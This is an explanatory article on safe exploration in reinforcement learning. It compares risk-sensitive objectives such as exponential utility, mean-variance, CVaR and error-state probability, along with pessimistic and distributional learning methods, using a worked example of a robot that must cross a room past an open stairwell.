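# Risk-sensitive objectives and curiosity rewards for safer exploration in reinforcement learning

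## Why exploration can be dangerous and where training can be changed

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. It takes an action, receives a number that scores the result, and over many repetitions learns to favour actions that score well. An agent can lose thousands of video games without harm, but a robot that tries one wrong movement may wreck itself or hurt somebody. Researchers on safe exploration study how an agent can collect the experience it needs without such accidents. One group of methods changes the quantity that the agent maximises. Risk-sensitive objectives give extra weight to bad outcomes. Curiosity bonuses reward the agent for new experience, and designers can adjust them to account for danger.

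### A robot, a room and a staircase

Suppose a robot has to cross a room to reach its charging dock, and there is an open stairwell in the middle of the floor. The shortest route takes ten steps and runs along the edge of the stairwell; a detour along the wall takes sixteen. The robot's position is the *state*, and its *actions* are steps in four directions. After each step it receives a *reward*: −1 for an ordinary step, +20 for the step onto the dock, and −100 for a fall. An *episode* is one attempt, which ends when the robot reaches the dock or falls.

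The *policy* is the rule by which the robot picks an action in each state. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over the episode, in which later rewards usually count for less through a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Without discounting (γ = 1), the short route earns 11 and the detour 5, while a fall on the fifth step yields −104. Standard reinforcement learning maximises the expected return, which is the average over all the ways an episode can go. With these rewards, the short route has the higher expected return unless the robot falls on more than about 5% of its crossings. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call this criterion risk-neutral because it ignores how widely returns vary around their average.

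Many algorithms find a good policy by way of a *value function*. V(s) is the expected return from state s onwards, and Q(s, a) is the expected return when the robot starts in s with action a. Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, keeps an estimate of Q for every pair of state and action and corrects one estimate after each step. The correction depends on the *temporal-difference (TD) error*, the gap between the value that the agent predicted and the value that the next reward and state suggest:

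TD error = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The algorithm adds a fraction η of the TD error to the old estimate, where η is the learning rate. Suppose the robot's estimate for "forward" in some square is 5, the step gives a reward of −1, the best estimate in the next square is 8, and γ = 0.9. The reward plus the discounted next estimate is −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2, so the TD error is 1.2, and with η = 0.5 the estimate rises to 5.6.

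If all estimates began at zero, the robot's first step into the stairwell produces a TD error of −100 and lowers the estimate for that step to −50. Before the fall, the step had the same estimate as any other untried step, so plain Q-learning can discover the danger only when the robot falls.

### Why random trials ignore danger

A robot that always took the action it currently estimated to be best would settle on the first tolerable route and never find a better one. It therefore has to explore, which means trying actions that look worse on current evidence so that it can learn what they do.

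The most common exploration method, epsilon-greedy, usually takes the action with the highest estimated value but, with a small probability ε, picks an action at random. If ε = 0.1 and one of four actions leads over the edge, the robot has a 2.5% chance of a random fall at each step beside the stairwell, and a 92% chance of at least one fall over a hundred such steps. The risk is the same even if the robot learned long ago to assign the stairs a very low value, because epsilon-greedy doesn't use those estimates when it picks at random.

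Softmax exploration, also called Boltzmann exploration, picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/τ), where Q(s, a) is the action's estimated value and a higher temperature τ makes the choice more random. Once the robot has fallen down the stairs, it will rarely repeat the step that caused the fall. Before the first fall, though, that step is as likely as any other untried step. An action that usually works but is occasionally fatal also keeps too high an estimate until the fatal outcome occurs. García and Fernández describe most exploration methods as blind to the risk of actions.

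Some exploration methods can be more dangerous than acting at random. The R-max algorithm treats poorly known transitions as if they gave the largest possible reward, so an unexplored stairwell attracts the robot. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) adds that exploring by following one plan over many steps could do more harm than random actions, because a coherent bad plan can take the agent further into danger.

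That paper stated the safe exploration problem in its standard form: how to ensure that exploratory actions do not have harmful or irrecoverable consequences that outweigh the long-term value of exploring. Its example is a cleaning robot that should experiment with mopping strategies but must not put a wet mop into an electrical outlet. This formulation allows some harm if the knowledge gained is worth it. A stricter view holds that some outcomes, called *catastrophes*, must never happen. Whether a mistake is merely costly or catastrophic usually depends on whether the agent can recover.

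### Mistakes that the agent cannot undo

An environment is *ergodic* if the agent can get from any state to any other by following a suitable policy. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) informally describes this as meaning that any mistake can be forgiven eventually. Some definitions are stronger than others. *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* requires only one policy under which the process is ergodic, while a performance guarantee in *Model-free Reinforcement Learning in Infinite-horizon Average-reward Markov Decision Processes* (2019) requires ergodicity under every fixed policy. If the fall breaks the robot permanently, the room with the staircase meets neither condition.

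Theorists assume ergodicity, meaning that every state can be reached from every other, because the agent can then make up any early loss later. This lets them prove results for agents that try all behaviours until they find the best one. According to *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025), nearly all of learning theory assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that the agent can recover from any error. Sometimes the assumption takes the form of periodic resets, where a simulated robot that falls reappears at the start. A less obvious form compares the agent with the best policy only from the agent's current state onwards. By that standard, a robot that has been wrecked by falling down stairs counts as optimal, because no action it could now take would improve the outcome.

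Without such an assumption, a good result can be impossible to guarantee. Plaut and colleagues give the example of an agent that faces two unknown actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, with no way to tell which is which. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved a more general version. They considered agents whose performance is sure to approach the best achievable from their current position in any environment that a computer could simulate. Such an agent has to keep testing everything, however long it has been running. As a result, with probability 1, it either is destroyed or loses all access to any means of destroying itself, which the paper counts as incapacitation. The proof's only condition on the true environment is that it doesn't offer near-maximal reward forever.

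The theorem covers agents that start out treating every computable environment as possible. A robot whose map marks the staircase has already ruled some out, so the result is best read as a proof that safe exploration needs information from outside the agent's own trials. A human mentor can supply it. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) showed that in general an algorithm either queries its mentor constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, but that the rate of queries can fall towards zero when the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn.

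Moldovan and Abbeel proposed restricting the agent to policies from which it can return to its home state with a user-set probability. Their example is a model helicopter that cannot recover on its own after a crash. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, object that reversibility is the wrong test for many tasks because it rules out good irreversible actions along with bad ones. This objection seems right for a robot that hands over parcels, which it may be unable to take back, but less important for one that is learning to fly.

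Ergodicity can also describe rewards. In *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026) call a reward process ergodic when the average over many parallel runs equals the average over time in one long run. They describe a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per step. A direct route takes ten steps but carries a 1% chance that someone in a crowd destroys the robot, while a safe route takes twenty steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip and the safe route 80, but a robot that always takes the direct route will almost surely be destroyed eventually.

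The short horizon causes most of the problem in this example. Over the robot's whole life, the safe route has the higher expected total reward from the 23rd trip onwards, so an agent trained on ordinary expected return over a long enough period would already choose it. Baumann and colleagues describe a harder case, in which a longer horizon does not help. An agent stakes everything it owns on repeated coin tosses, gaining 50% on heads and losing 40% on tails. Its expected wealth grows by 5% per toss because a few enormous winners raise the average, but the most likely wealth shrinks by about 5% per toss, and in the simulations almost every agent ended near zero.

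### Safe while learning, or safe once trained

*Training-time safety* means few or no harmful events during learning. It must be measured separately from the safety of the final policy, because a system can have one without the other. A robot may fall four hundred times in training and then cross the room flawlessly for years. Another may never fall in training because there is a railing round the stairwell, then fall on its first day without the railing. Training-time safety hardly matters if all training takes place in a simulator, but it matters a great deal for the factory robot arm described in OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated test environments. At the start of learning, the arm may flail at random and hit people nearby.

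Ray and colleagues, whose paper introduced those environments, therefore recommended three measurements: the return of the final policy, its cost in unsafe events, and the cost rate, which is the total cost over all of training divided by the number of steps. The last two can diverge widely, as their comparison of a standard algorithm, PPO, with a version that raises a penalty whenever costs exceed a limit shows. The penalised version's final policies exceeded the limit by less than 3% as much as PPO's did, but its cost rate was still about a quarter of PPO's. Its return was also about a quarter of PPO's. The two cost figures are not directly comparable, because the cost rate also counts costs within the limit, but anyone who looked only at the final policy would have missed most of the unsafe steps.

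*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) points out that the cost rate, as an average, may also hide how severe the unsafe behaviour was. A hundred separate unsafe steps give the same average as one unbroken run of a hundred. The paper therefore proposes measuring the longest unbroken runs of unsafe steps. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, set a stricter standard than any average over training. They require the safety limit to hold in every training episode, and accept poor task performance along the way.

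### Bad luck and missing data

A robot can fall because the floor is slippery or because the robot has never tested it. The first risk comes from *inherent randomness*, which remains however much the agent learns. The second comes from *model uncertainty*, which is due to a lack of data and shrinks as the agent collects more. García and Fernández likewise distinguish the system's randomness from parameters that the agent does not know exactly.

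Suppose a wet patch beside the stairs makes the robot slip on 5% of its steps there. After ten steps, there is a 60% chance that it has not slipped, in which case it can hardly tell this floor from a safe one. After a thousand steps, its estimate of the slip rate will typically be within one percentage point of the truth, but the robot will still slip on 5% of its steps because exploring doesn't make the floor less slippery.

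Model uncertainty can make exploration dangerous even in a deterministic environment. Moldovan and Abbeel give the example of two possible worlds, each with probability one half. Both have a way back, but it is different in each, and the agent cannot tell which world it is in, so setting out is unsafe.

The two kinds of uncertainty call for different responses. The robot can only avoid inherent randomness or accept the risk, whereas model uncertainty is a reason to gather information, preferably somewhere less steep. A method that doesn't distinguish them may steer the robot away from harmless places only because they are new, or send it back to the wet patch repeatedly to try to learn more.

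### Four places to intervene

A designer can build safety into the reward with a *safety penalty*, which subtracts an amount for harmful or dangerous events. The agent then learns from r − λc, where r is the original reward, c measures the danger, and λ sets the penalty's weight. In the staircase example, raising the penalty for a fall from 100 to 1,000 means the short route stops being worth taking when about 0.6% of attempts end in a fall, rather than about 5%. A curiosity bonus also changes the reward, but it is added instead of subtracted.

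The designer can also leave the rewards alone and change the objective, replacing the expected return with a *risk measure*, a rule that summarizes the distribution of returns as one number and gives extra weight to bad outcomes. If the robot falls on 2% of its short crossings, their expected return is 8.7, which is still higher than the detour's 5. One risk measure, the average return over the worst 5% of crossings, is −35, well below the detour's 5.

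Another option is to change only how the agent chooses its exploratory actions, keeping the reward and the objective the same. The robot might pick its random steps only from those with a low estimated risk. This option overlaps with the others because, as García and Fernández note, an agent with a different objective also explores differently.

These three interventions are the main subject of the sections that follow. Their standard of comparison is the fourth, a constraint or safeguard that stands outside the quantity the agent maximises. The *constrained objective* keeps the return and the harm in separate accounts:

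maximise E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d

Here cₜ is the cost at step t, for instance 1 for a fall and 0 otherwise, and d is the limit that the designer sets. OpenAI illustrates the advantage of a constraint with a self-driving car. Under an ordinary reward, the designer must guess a fixed penalty for collisions. A constraint lets the designer choose an acceptable collision rate instead, and the algorithm adjusts the penalty until the car meets that rate. Constraints are often implemented this way, through a penalty whose size changes during training.

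The formula limits only the average cost, so with d = 0.01 and no discounting it allows one fall per hundred crossings, which is too many if a fall is catastrophic. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists stricter variants, including one that requires the cost to stay below the limit at every step with probability 1. Researchers who also want safety during learning tend to use that form.

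A shield goes further and overrides the agent's choice. Simple shields include a barrier around a robot arm, or a hard-coded routine that makes a helicopter climb when it gets too close to the ground. Amodei and colleagues accept that such rules work well when few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them, but doubt that anyone could list every way an agent running a power grid could fail. Wendl and colleagues' algorithm doesn't need such a list. It adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of future cost, and switches to a cautious backup policy before the total reaches the limit. This requires a measurable cost and a backup policy that is safe from the start, and the guarantee holds only with high probability.

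## Risk measures that can replace the expected return

Researchers have proposed many risk measures that an agent could maximise instead of the expected return, and these can rank the same policies differently. We can compare them using the robot's choice of route, with simpler numbers. Route A runs beside the stairwell and returns 10 with probability 0.95, or −60 with probability 0.05 if the robot falls. Route B runs along the wall and always returns 6. The expected return of A is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 60 = 6.5, so a risk-neutral robot takes A and falls on about one trip in twenty.

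The formulas below treat R as a return, so higher values are better. Finance texts often measure losses instead, which reverses the signs.

### The worst case

The most cautious rule judges a policy by the lowest return it can produce:

maximise over policies: min R

Under the minimax criterion, route A scores −60 and route B scores 6. *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Heger, 1994) proposed this criterion for reinforcement learning, together with a version of Q-learning that optimises it. In an example from Heger that García and Fernández reproduce, one policy has an expected return of 311 + 2γ but can return as little as 44 + 2γ, while another always returns 310 + 2γ. A risk-neutral agent picks the first policy, which returns one point more on average but risks returning 266 points less than the second.

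The worst-case criterion ignores probability. If the robot fell on one crossing in a million, A would still score −60 and the robot would still take the detour. If the detour also carried a tiny chance of a fall, the two routes could have the same worst case, and the criterion would not favor the safer one. Mihatsch and Neuneier (2002) call the approach typically too restrictive in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*. Heger also proposed a milder version, which ignores bad returns whose probability is below a chosen level.

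### Exponential utility

Exponential utility keeps the probabilities but gives bad returns extra weight. It transforms each return with an exponential function, averages the results and converts the average back into a return:

U(R) = (1/β) · log E[exp(βR)]

Howard and Matheson (1972), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, showed how to find policies that maximise the certain equivalent, which is the guaranteed return that the agent would accept in place of the uncertain one. A negative risk parameter β makes the agent risk-averse.

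With β = −0.05, a successful crossing on route A contributes exp(−0.5) ≈ 0.61 and a fall contributes exp(3) ≈ 20.1. Their weighted average is 0.95 × 0.61 + 0.05 × 20.1 ≈ 1.58. Falls account for 64% of this average, although they make up only 5% of the crossings. The logarithm of 1.58 is about 0.46, and dividing it by −0.05 gives route A a score of about −9.2. Route B scores 6 because the measure leaves a certain return unchanged.

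The size of β sets the degree of caution. The two routes score about the same at β = −0.004, and A scores higher if β is closer to zero. As β becomes very negative, A's score approaches the worst case, −60.

For small β, exponential utility is close to the mean with a correction for variance. The derivation uses the standard series for the exponential and the logarithm:

E[exp(βR)] = 1 + βE[R] + (β²/2)E[R²] + …

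log(1 + x) = x − x²/2 + …

Substituting the first series into the second and keeping terms up to β² gives

log E[exp(βR)] = βE[R] + (β²/2)(E[R²] − E[R]²) + …

The bracket is the variance of R. Division by β then gives

U(R) = E[R] + (β/2) · Var(R) + …

With a negative β, the second term subtracts from the mean. The variance of route A is 232.75, so the approximation gives 6.5 − 0.025 × 232.75 ≈ 0.7. That is far above the exact −9.2, because β = −0.05 is not small when a fall scores 70 points less than a success. The next term in the series, which reflects how lopsided the returns are, subtracts another 6.1.

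Papers differ on the sign of β, and García and Fernández's survey is itself inconsistent. Its general definition assigns risk aversion to positive β, but its discussion of the expansion correctly assigns it to negative β. Mortensen and Talebi (2026) note in *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* that the field has no consensus. They put a minus sign in front of β in their formula, so positive values are risk-averse. They also call the measure entropic risk, its other common name.

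### Mean minus variance

A simpler objective keeps only the first two terms of that series:

E[R] − k · Var(R)

Here k sets how heavily the criterion penalizes variability. Markowitz made this criterion popular in finance in 1952. With k = 0.025, which matches β = −0.05, route A scores 0.7 and route B scores 6.

Variance rises with good surprises as well as bad ones, so penalising it can make a robot reject a better route. Suppose that route C is the same as B except that on one trip in ten the robot finds something worth an extra 100 points. C never returns less than B. Its mean is 16 and its variance is 900, so its score is 16 − 22.5 = −6.5. A robot that maximised this score would choose B over C. It would also choose A over C, even though it sometimes falls down the stairs on A. Exponential utility at β = −0.05 gives C a score of 8.1, above B, because a higher return can never lower the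 score.

García and Fernández add that variance can understate rare but severe outcomes. They also cite Mannor and Tsitsiklis, who showed that optimising mean minus variance over many steps is computationally intractable in general and can lead to counterintuitive policies.

### The probability of an error state

A policy can also be dangerous and have hardly any variance. Geibel (2001), in *Reinforcement Learning with Bounded Risk*, therefore dropped variance and defined risk as the probability of entering a fatal state. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, developed the idea for what they call error states, which are states that are undesirable or dangerous to enter:

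risk(s) = P(the agent enters an error state, starting from s) = E[Σ cₜ]

The cost cₜ is 1 at the step on which the agent enters an error state and 0 at every other step. Since the episode ends there, the sum of the costs is either 0 or 1, and its average is the probability of entering an error state. An agent can therefore estimate risk the same way it estimates a return. The sum has no discount factor. With γ = 0.9, a fall on the fiftieth step would add only about 0.005 to the sum instead of 1.

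Route A has a risk of 5% and route B has a risk of zero. Risk and return are on different scales, so the designer has to decide how to combine them. Geibel and Wysotzki use a constrained objective, looking for the policy with the best return among those whose risk is below a limit set by the user.

Geibel and Wysotzki compared the measures in a 6 × 6 grid world. A policy that headed straight for the error states had no higher variance than a good policy. This can happen, for example, if reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and everything else gives 0. A policy that reaches the goal on 90% of runs then has a variance of 0.09, the same as one that fails on 90% of runs, and a policy that always fails has zero variance. The worst case could not distinguish the policies either, since it was the same for every policy in the grid. In a second problem, the control of a tank, they found a policy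 whose return had zero variance even though it could enter error states.

With payoffs of 1 and 0, the mean would still distinguish the good policy from the bad one, so mean minus variance might choose correctly, but the variance term would have contributed nothing to safety. Exponential utility equates risk with variance only for small β, so García and Fernández go too far when they extend the objection to it on that ground.

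Geibel and Wysotzki's measure is limited because it treats all error states alike. A robot bumping into a chair counts the same as a robot falling downstairs if the designer has labelled both outcomes as errors.

### CVaR and rare disasters

CVaR is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes, so it lies between the worst case and the mean. With α = 0.1, the worst tenth of trips on route A consists of the 5% that end in a fall and another 5% that succeed, so CVaR is (−60 + 10)/2 = −25. At α = 0.05 it is −60, and at α = 1 it equals the mean, 6.5. Route A has a higher CVaR than route B only if α is above 0.875.

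A related measure, *value at risk*, is the return at the edge of the bad tail. On route A only 5% of trips return less than 10, so the value at risk for the worst tenth is 10. It would still be 10 if a fall lost a million points, because the measure ignores how low the returns beyond that edge are. Heger's milder criterion ignores this too.

The usual formula for CVaR, given here for returns, is

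CVaR(R) = max over η of { η − (1/α) · E[max(η − R, 0)] }

The number η is a target, and the expectation is the average shortfall below it. For route A, the best target is 10. The robot misses it by 70 on 5% of trips, so the average shortfall is 3.5. Dividing by α = 0.1 gives 35, so the CVaR is 10 − 35 = −25. Some texts define CVaR as the mean of all returns at or below the value at risk. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) explains that this simpler definition requires a continuous distribution. On route A, it would average over every trip and give 6.5 instead of −25.

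None of these return-based measures guarantees that an agent will avoid a catastrophe. Route D is a safer version of route A, with the robot falling once in a thousand trips on D instead of once in twenty on A. The table gives the scores of all four routes, with β = −0.05, k = 0.025 and α = 0.1.

| Measure | A: 5% falls | B: no falls | C: B with a lucky bonus | D: 0.1% falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
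| Expected return | 6.5 | 6 | 16 | 9.9 |
| Worst case | −60 | 6 | 6 | −60 |
| Exponential utility | −9.2 | 6 | 8.1 | 9.4 |
| Mean minus variance | 0.7 | 6 | −6.5 | 9.8 |
| CVaR | −25 | 6 | 6 | 9.3 |
| Probability of a fall | 5% | 0 | 0 | 0.1% |

Only the worst case and the probability of a fall rank B above D. If one fall is unacceptable, the other measures are wrong for this choice, because in them the many successes offset the fall.

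Exponential utility and CVaR do change if the fall is given a larger negative return. If the fall on route D returned −600, CVaR would drop to 3.9 and exponential utility to about −460, while the expected return would still be 9.4. Both measures can therefore reflect a catastrophe, but only if the designer has given it a large enough negative reward and has set α or β to give the tail enough weight. Variance measures only spread. The probability of an error state measures danger directly, without a numerical penalty, although someone must still identify the error states.

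### Coherence and altered probabilities

Mathematicians call a risk measure *coherent* if it meets four conditions. For returns, with ρ as the measure, they are:

- X ≥ Y in every case implies ρ(X) ≥ ρ(Y).
- ρ(X + c) = ρ(X) + c for any fixed amount c.
- ρ(mX) = mρ(X) for any positive m.
- ρ(X + Y) ≥ ρ(X) + ρ(Y), so combining two gambles never adds risk.

Mean minus variance breaks the first condition, as route C shows. Exponential utility breaks the third. If the designer doubles all the rewards on route A, its score at β = −0.05 falls from −9.2 to −60.4, rather than to −18.3. In some settings this is reasonable, since a loss twice as large may be more than twice as harmful. But β then has to change whenever somebody rescales the rewards. CVaR satisfies all four conditions, as do the expected return and the worst case.

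Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz show that exponential utility and CVaR belong to one family, the optimized certainty equivalents, and that both amount to averaging the return under pessimistic probabilities. CVaR at 10% can multiply the probability of any outcome by up to ten. On route A, this raises the chance of a fall from 5% to 50%, and the average becomes −25. Exponential utility at β = −0.05 raises the chance of a fall to 64%, then adds to the average an amount that depends on how far the altered probabilities are from the real ones.

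García and Fernández cite proofs by Osogami and by Moldovan and Abbeel that maximising exponential utility is equivalent to solving a worst-case problem over possible models, which links aversion to bad luck with caution about a faulty model. Bad luck and a faulty model still have different consequences when the robot repeats a task. Suppose the robot is 90% sure that the floor on route A is dry, in which case it will never fall there, but if the floor is wet it will fall half the time. The chance of a fall on a single crossing is still 5%, so the distribution of returns is the same as before and every measure in the table gives the same score. Over a hundred crossings, however, the robot either never falls or falls about fifty times.

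A designer can treat model uncertainty separately by applying the risk measure to the expected returns under the possible models. CVaR at 10% is then the expected return on the wet floor, which is −25. If the robot knows that the rate of falls is 5%, there is only one model, and the same calculation gives 6.5.

### Risk over a whole trip or at every step

A *static* risk measure applies to the total return, while a *dynamic* one, also called nested or recursive, applies again at each step to everything that is still to come:

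static: ρ(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

dynamic: V(s) = r + γ · ρ(V(s′))

The two calculations agree for the expected return but can lead to different choices for CVaR. Suppose a lift normally takes the robot straight to its dock, for a return of 12, but is out of order on one trip in ten. On those trips the robot must take route A or route B. Viewed from before the robot sets out, the worst tenth of its trips are those on which the lift fails. Route A has an average return of 6.5 over those trips and route B has 6, so the plan with the best static CVaR is to take A if the lift fails.

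Then the lift fails. If the robot now calculates CVaR from where it stands, it averages the worst tenth of outcomes for each route alone. Route A scores −25 and route B scores 6, so the robot abandons its plan.

Static CVaR lacks *time consistency*, which *Ergodic Risk Measures* (Rojas and Lee, 2025) describes in terms of whether an agent's ranking of plans by risk can change when it receives new information. Under a time-consistent measure, a plan that scores at least as well as another in every situation that could come next also scores at least as well now. Plan B is as good as plan A if the lift works and better if it doesn't, yet static CVaR scores plan A higher at the outset.

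One remedy, used in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning Based on Convex Scoring Functions* (Han, Liu and Yu, 2025), is to add the costs accumulated so far to the state and hold a target such as η fixed while the agent plans. With η = 10, the average shortfall is 3.5 on route A and 4 on route B, so the robot keeps to A when the lift fails. This makes the robot consistent but not more careful. It still accepts a 5% chance of falling, because it evaluated that risk as part of a journey on which the lift would probably work.

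Under dynamic CVaR, the robot at the broken lift prefers the cautious option, B, with a score of 6, and the calculation at the start uses this value. However, the pessimism of dynamic CVaR builds up from step to step. Plan A scores −25 before the robot sets out, although only one trip in two hundred would end in a fall, because the calculation takes the worst tenth of the worst tenth. Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, describe the same trade-off. Static measures may let an agent enter high-risk states as long as the risk of the whole run is controlled, while dynamic measures discourage this but can be overly conservative. For a robot that cannot recover from a fall, the dynamic version seems the better default.

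Exponential utility avoids the inconsistency if there is no discounting, because calculating it step by step then gives the same result as calculating it on the total. Discounting brings the inconsistency back because it shrinks later rewards, which has the same effect as moving β towards zero. The agent may therefore take a risk late in an episode that it would have refused in the same state earlier.

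Dynamic measures are practical because they let the agent calculate the value of a state from the values of the states that follow, as in Q-learning. This method, called dynamic programming, works for far fewer measures when the risk comes from uncertainty about the model. In *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026) studied measures that depend only on the distribution of expected returns across the possible models. They proved that, under mild further conditions, dynamic programming works for only three of these measures: the worst expected return across the models, the best and the average. A designer who wants something in between, such as CVaR over models, has to enlarge the state, apply the measure at each step or optimise the policy directly.

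## Learning a risk-sensitive policy from experience

The last section calculated scores from known probabilities. A real robot isn't given the 5% probability that a trip on route A ends in a fall, so it has to estimate that probability from experience. Researchers have developed four families of methods for learning under this kind of risk. One assumes the worst outcome, one gives extra weight to outcomes that are worse than expected, one learns the whole distribution of returns, and one adjusts the policy directly from its worst episodes.

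### Rare falls and sample size

All of these methods need examples of the bad outcome. If the robot tries route A twenty times, the probability that it never falls is 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36. In that case all twenty returns are 10, and so are their mean, CVaR and worst case. Route B returns 6, so even the most cautious robot picks A. The robot needs 59 tries for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, and on average it falls about three times in that many tries. On route D, where one trip in a thousand ends in a fall, it needs about 3,000 tries for the same chance.

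Mortensen and Talebi calculated how the number of samples needed depends on the risk measure. For dynamic CVaR, which considers only the worst fraction α of outcomes, the number needed for a fixed accuracy in the hardest environments grows as 1/α². An agent that considers the worst 1% of outcomes may therefore need a hundred times as many samples as one that considers the worst 10%. For the worst-case criterion, no finite number is enough for every environment. The proof compares a world in which an action always succeeds with one in which it succeeds with a probability p just below 1. The worst case is success in the first world and failure in the second, but N trials in the second world all succeed with probability pᴺ, which is close to 1 for any N if p is close enough to 1.

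Mortensen and Talebi assume a simulator that the agent can query from any state, so extra samples take only computing time, whereas a robot that learns in a real room falls while collecting some of its samples.

### Pessimistic Q-learning

Heger's version of Q-learning for the worst-case criterion, called Q̂-learning ("Q-hat"), keeps the lowest value it has found so far:

Q̂(s, a) ← min( Q̂(s, a), r + γ · max Q̂(s′, a′) )

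The estimates have to start high because this update can only lower them. Suppose the robot starts with an estimate of 20 for each route. Its first successful trip on route A lowers that route's estimate to 10, where it stays until the first fall lowers it to −60. Later successes can't raise it. With plain Q-learning and a learning rate of 0.1, the same fall would lower the estimate only from 10 to 3, and further successes would raise it again.

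A Q̂-learning agent therefore needs to experience a disaster only once to learn from it, which is useful when disasters do serious harm. However, a single faulty sensor reading has the same permanent effect, and the agent can become too pessimistic to make progress. García and Fernández describe an experiment by Gaskett (2003) in a cliff world, a grid with a drop along one side, in which moves had partly random outcomes and the Q̂-learning agent never reached its goal. A likely reason is that when the agent can slip on any step, it could fall from almost every square, so the worst case gives it little reason to prefer one direction to another.

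Gaskett proposed a compromise called β-pessimistic Q-learning. It moves the estimate for an action towards the target

r + γ · [ (1 − β) · max Q(s′, a′) + β · min Q(s′, a′) ]

With β = 0, this is ordinary Q-learning. As β rises, the target gives more weight to the worst action available in the next state. For example, if the next state is a square beside the stairwell, the best action might be worth 8 and stepping over the edge −100. With β = 0.5, γ = 1 and a reward of −1, the target is −1 + 4 − 50 = −47, compared with 7 in ordinary Q-learning.

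Gaskett's minimum guards against the agent's own bad choices, rather than the bad luck that Heger's guards against. It gives the square beside the stairwell a low value even if the floor is dry and a robot that acts sensibly would never fall there. This makes some sense for a robot that explores at random, but β = 0.5 greatly overstates the danger, since the epsilon-greedy robot in the earlier example stepped over the edge on only 2.5% of its steps beside the stairs.

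In Gaskett's experiment, the agent with β = 0.5 was about as pessimistic as the Q̂-learning agent but did sometimes reach the goal. García and Fernández report whether the agents reached the goal but not how many times they fell during training, so their account does not show whether either form of pessimism made learning safer.

### Rescaled temporal-difference errors

Mihatsch and Neuneier's method does not assume the worst. It changes how strongly the agent reacts to good and bad surprises. A positive TD error means that things went better than the agent predicted, and a negative one means that they went worse. If δ is the TD error and η the learning rate, the update is

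V ← V + η(1 − κ)δ if δ is positive

V ← V + η(1 + κ)δ if δ is negative

The designer sets κ between −1 and 1. At κ = 0 the rule is the ordinary one, and positive values make the agent risk-averse. With κ = 0.5, the rule multiplies good surprises by 0.5 and bad ones by 1.5.

The learned value settles where the upward and downward corrections cancel out on average. On route A, a success exceeds the estimate V by 10 − V and happens 95% of the time, while a fall misses it by V + 60 and happens 5% of the time:

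0.95 × 0.5 × (10 − V) = 0.05 × 1.5 × (V + 60)

The solution is V ≈ 0.45, compared with 6.5 under the ordinary rule. At this value and a learning rate of 0.1, one fall lowers the estimate by about 9.1 and one success raises it by about 0.48, so it takes nineteen successes to make up for one fall. Route B always returns 6, so its TD errors shrink to zero and its value settles at 6 whatever the weights are. The agent therefore picks B, as it would for any κ above about 0.07.

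The rule also avoids the mistake that mean minus variance made on route C, which is route B with an occasional bonus of 100. Good surprises get less weight under this rule, but they never lower a route's value. With κ = 0.5, C has a value of about 9.6, so the agent prefers it to B.

The rule learns an *expectile*, a kind of lopsided average. *Actor-Critic Algorithm for Dynamic Expectile and CVaR* (Luo and Delage, 2026) defines it as the value that minimises an average squared error in which shortfalls have weight 1 − α and surpluses α. Setting α = 0.25 gives shortfalls three times the weight of surpluses, the same ratio as κ = 0.5. Expectiles with α up to 0.5 are coherent, unlike exponential utility. García and Fernández note that Mihatsch and Neuneier's rule nevertheless has the same limiting behaviour as exponential utility, and both approach the worst case as κ approaches 1.

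The agent no longer learns what its actions are worth on average. García and Fernández raise this objection to methods that distort the values, and add that the resulting policy may be too pessimistic. In the example, the designer sees a value of 0.45 for route A and cannot tell that the robot gives up half a point per trip by taking B. The agent would have to learn the ordinary value separately. In tasks with many steps, the rule also reweights the surprise at every step, so its caution builds up as described earlier for dynamic risk measures.

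### Learning the whole distribution of returns

*Distributional reinforcement learning* estimates the full distribution of returns instead of only the average. In one common version, used in *Beyond CVaR* (Moghimi and Ku, 2025), the agent learns a fixed number of quantiles for each state and action. The quantile at level τ is the return that a fraction τ of episodes fall below. With twenty quantiles, the levels are 2.5%, 7.5% and so on up to 97.5%.

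In its simplest form, the update raises a quantile estimate by ητ when a new return is above it and lowers it by η(1 − τ) when the return is below it. The lowest of the twenty quantiles has τ = 0.025. While its estimate is between −60 and 10 on route A, successes raise it by an average of 0.95 × 0.025η ≈ 0.024η per trip and falls reduce it by an average of 0.05 × 0.975η ≈ 0.049η, so it drops to −60. For the next quantile, with τ = 0.075, the increases outweigh the decreases and the estimate rises to 10, as do the other eighteen.

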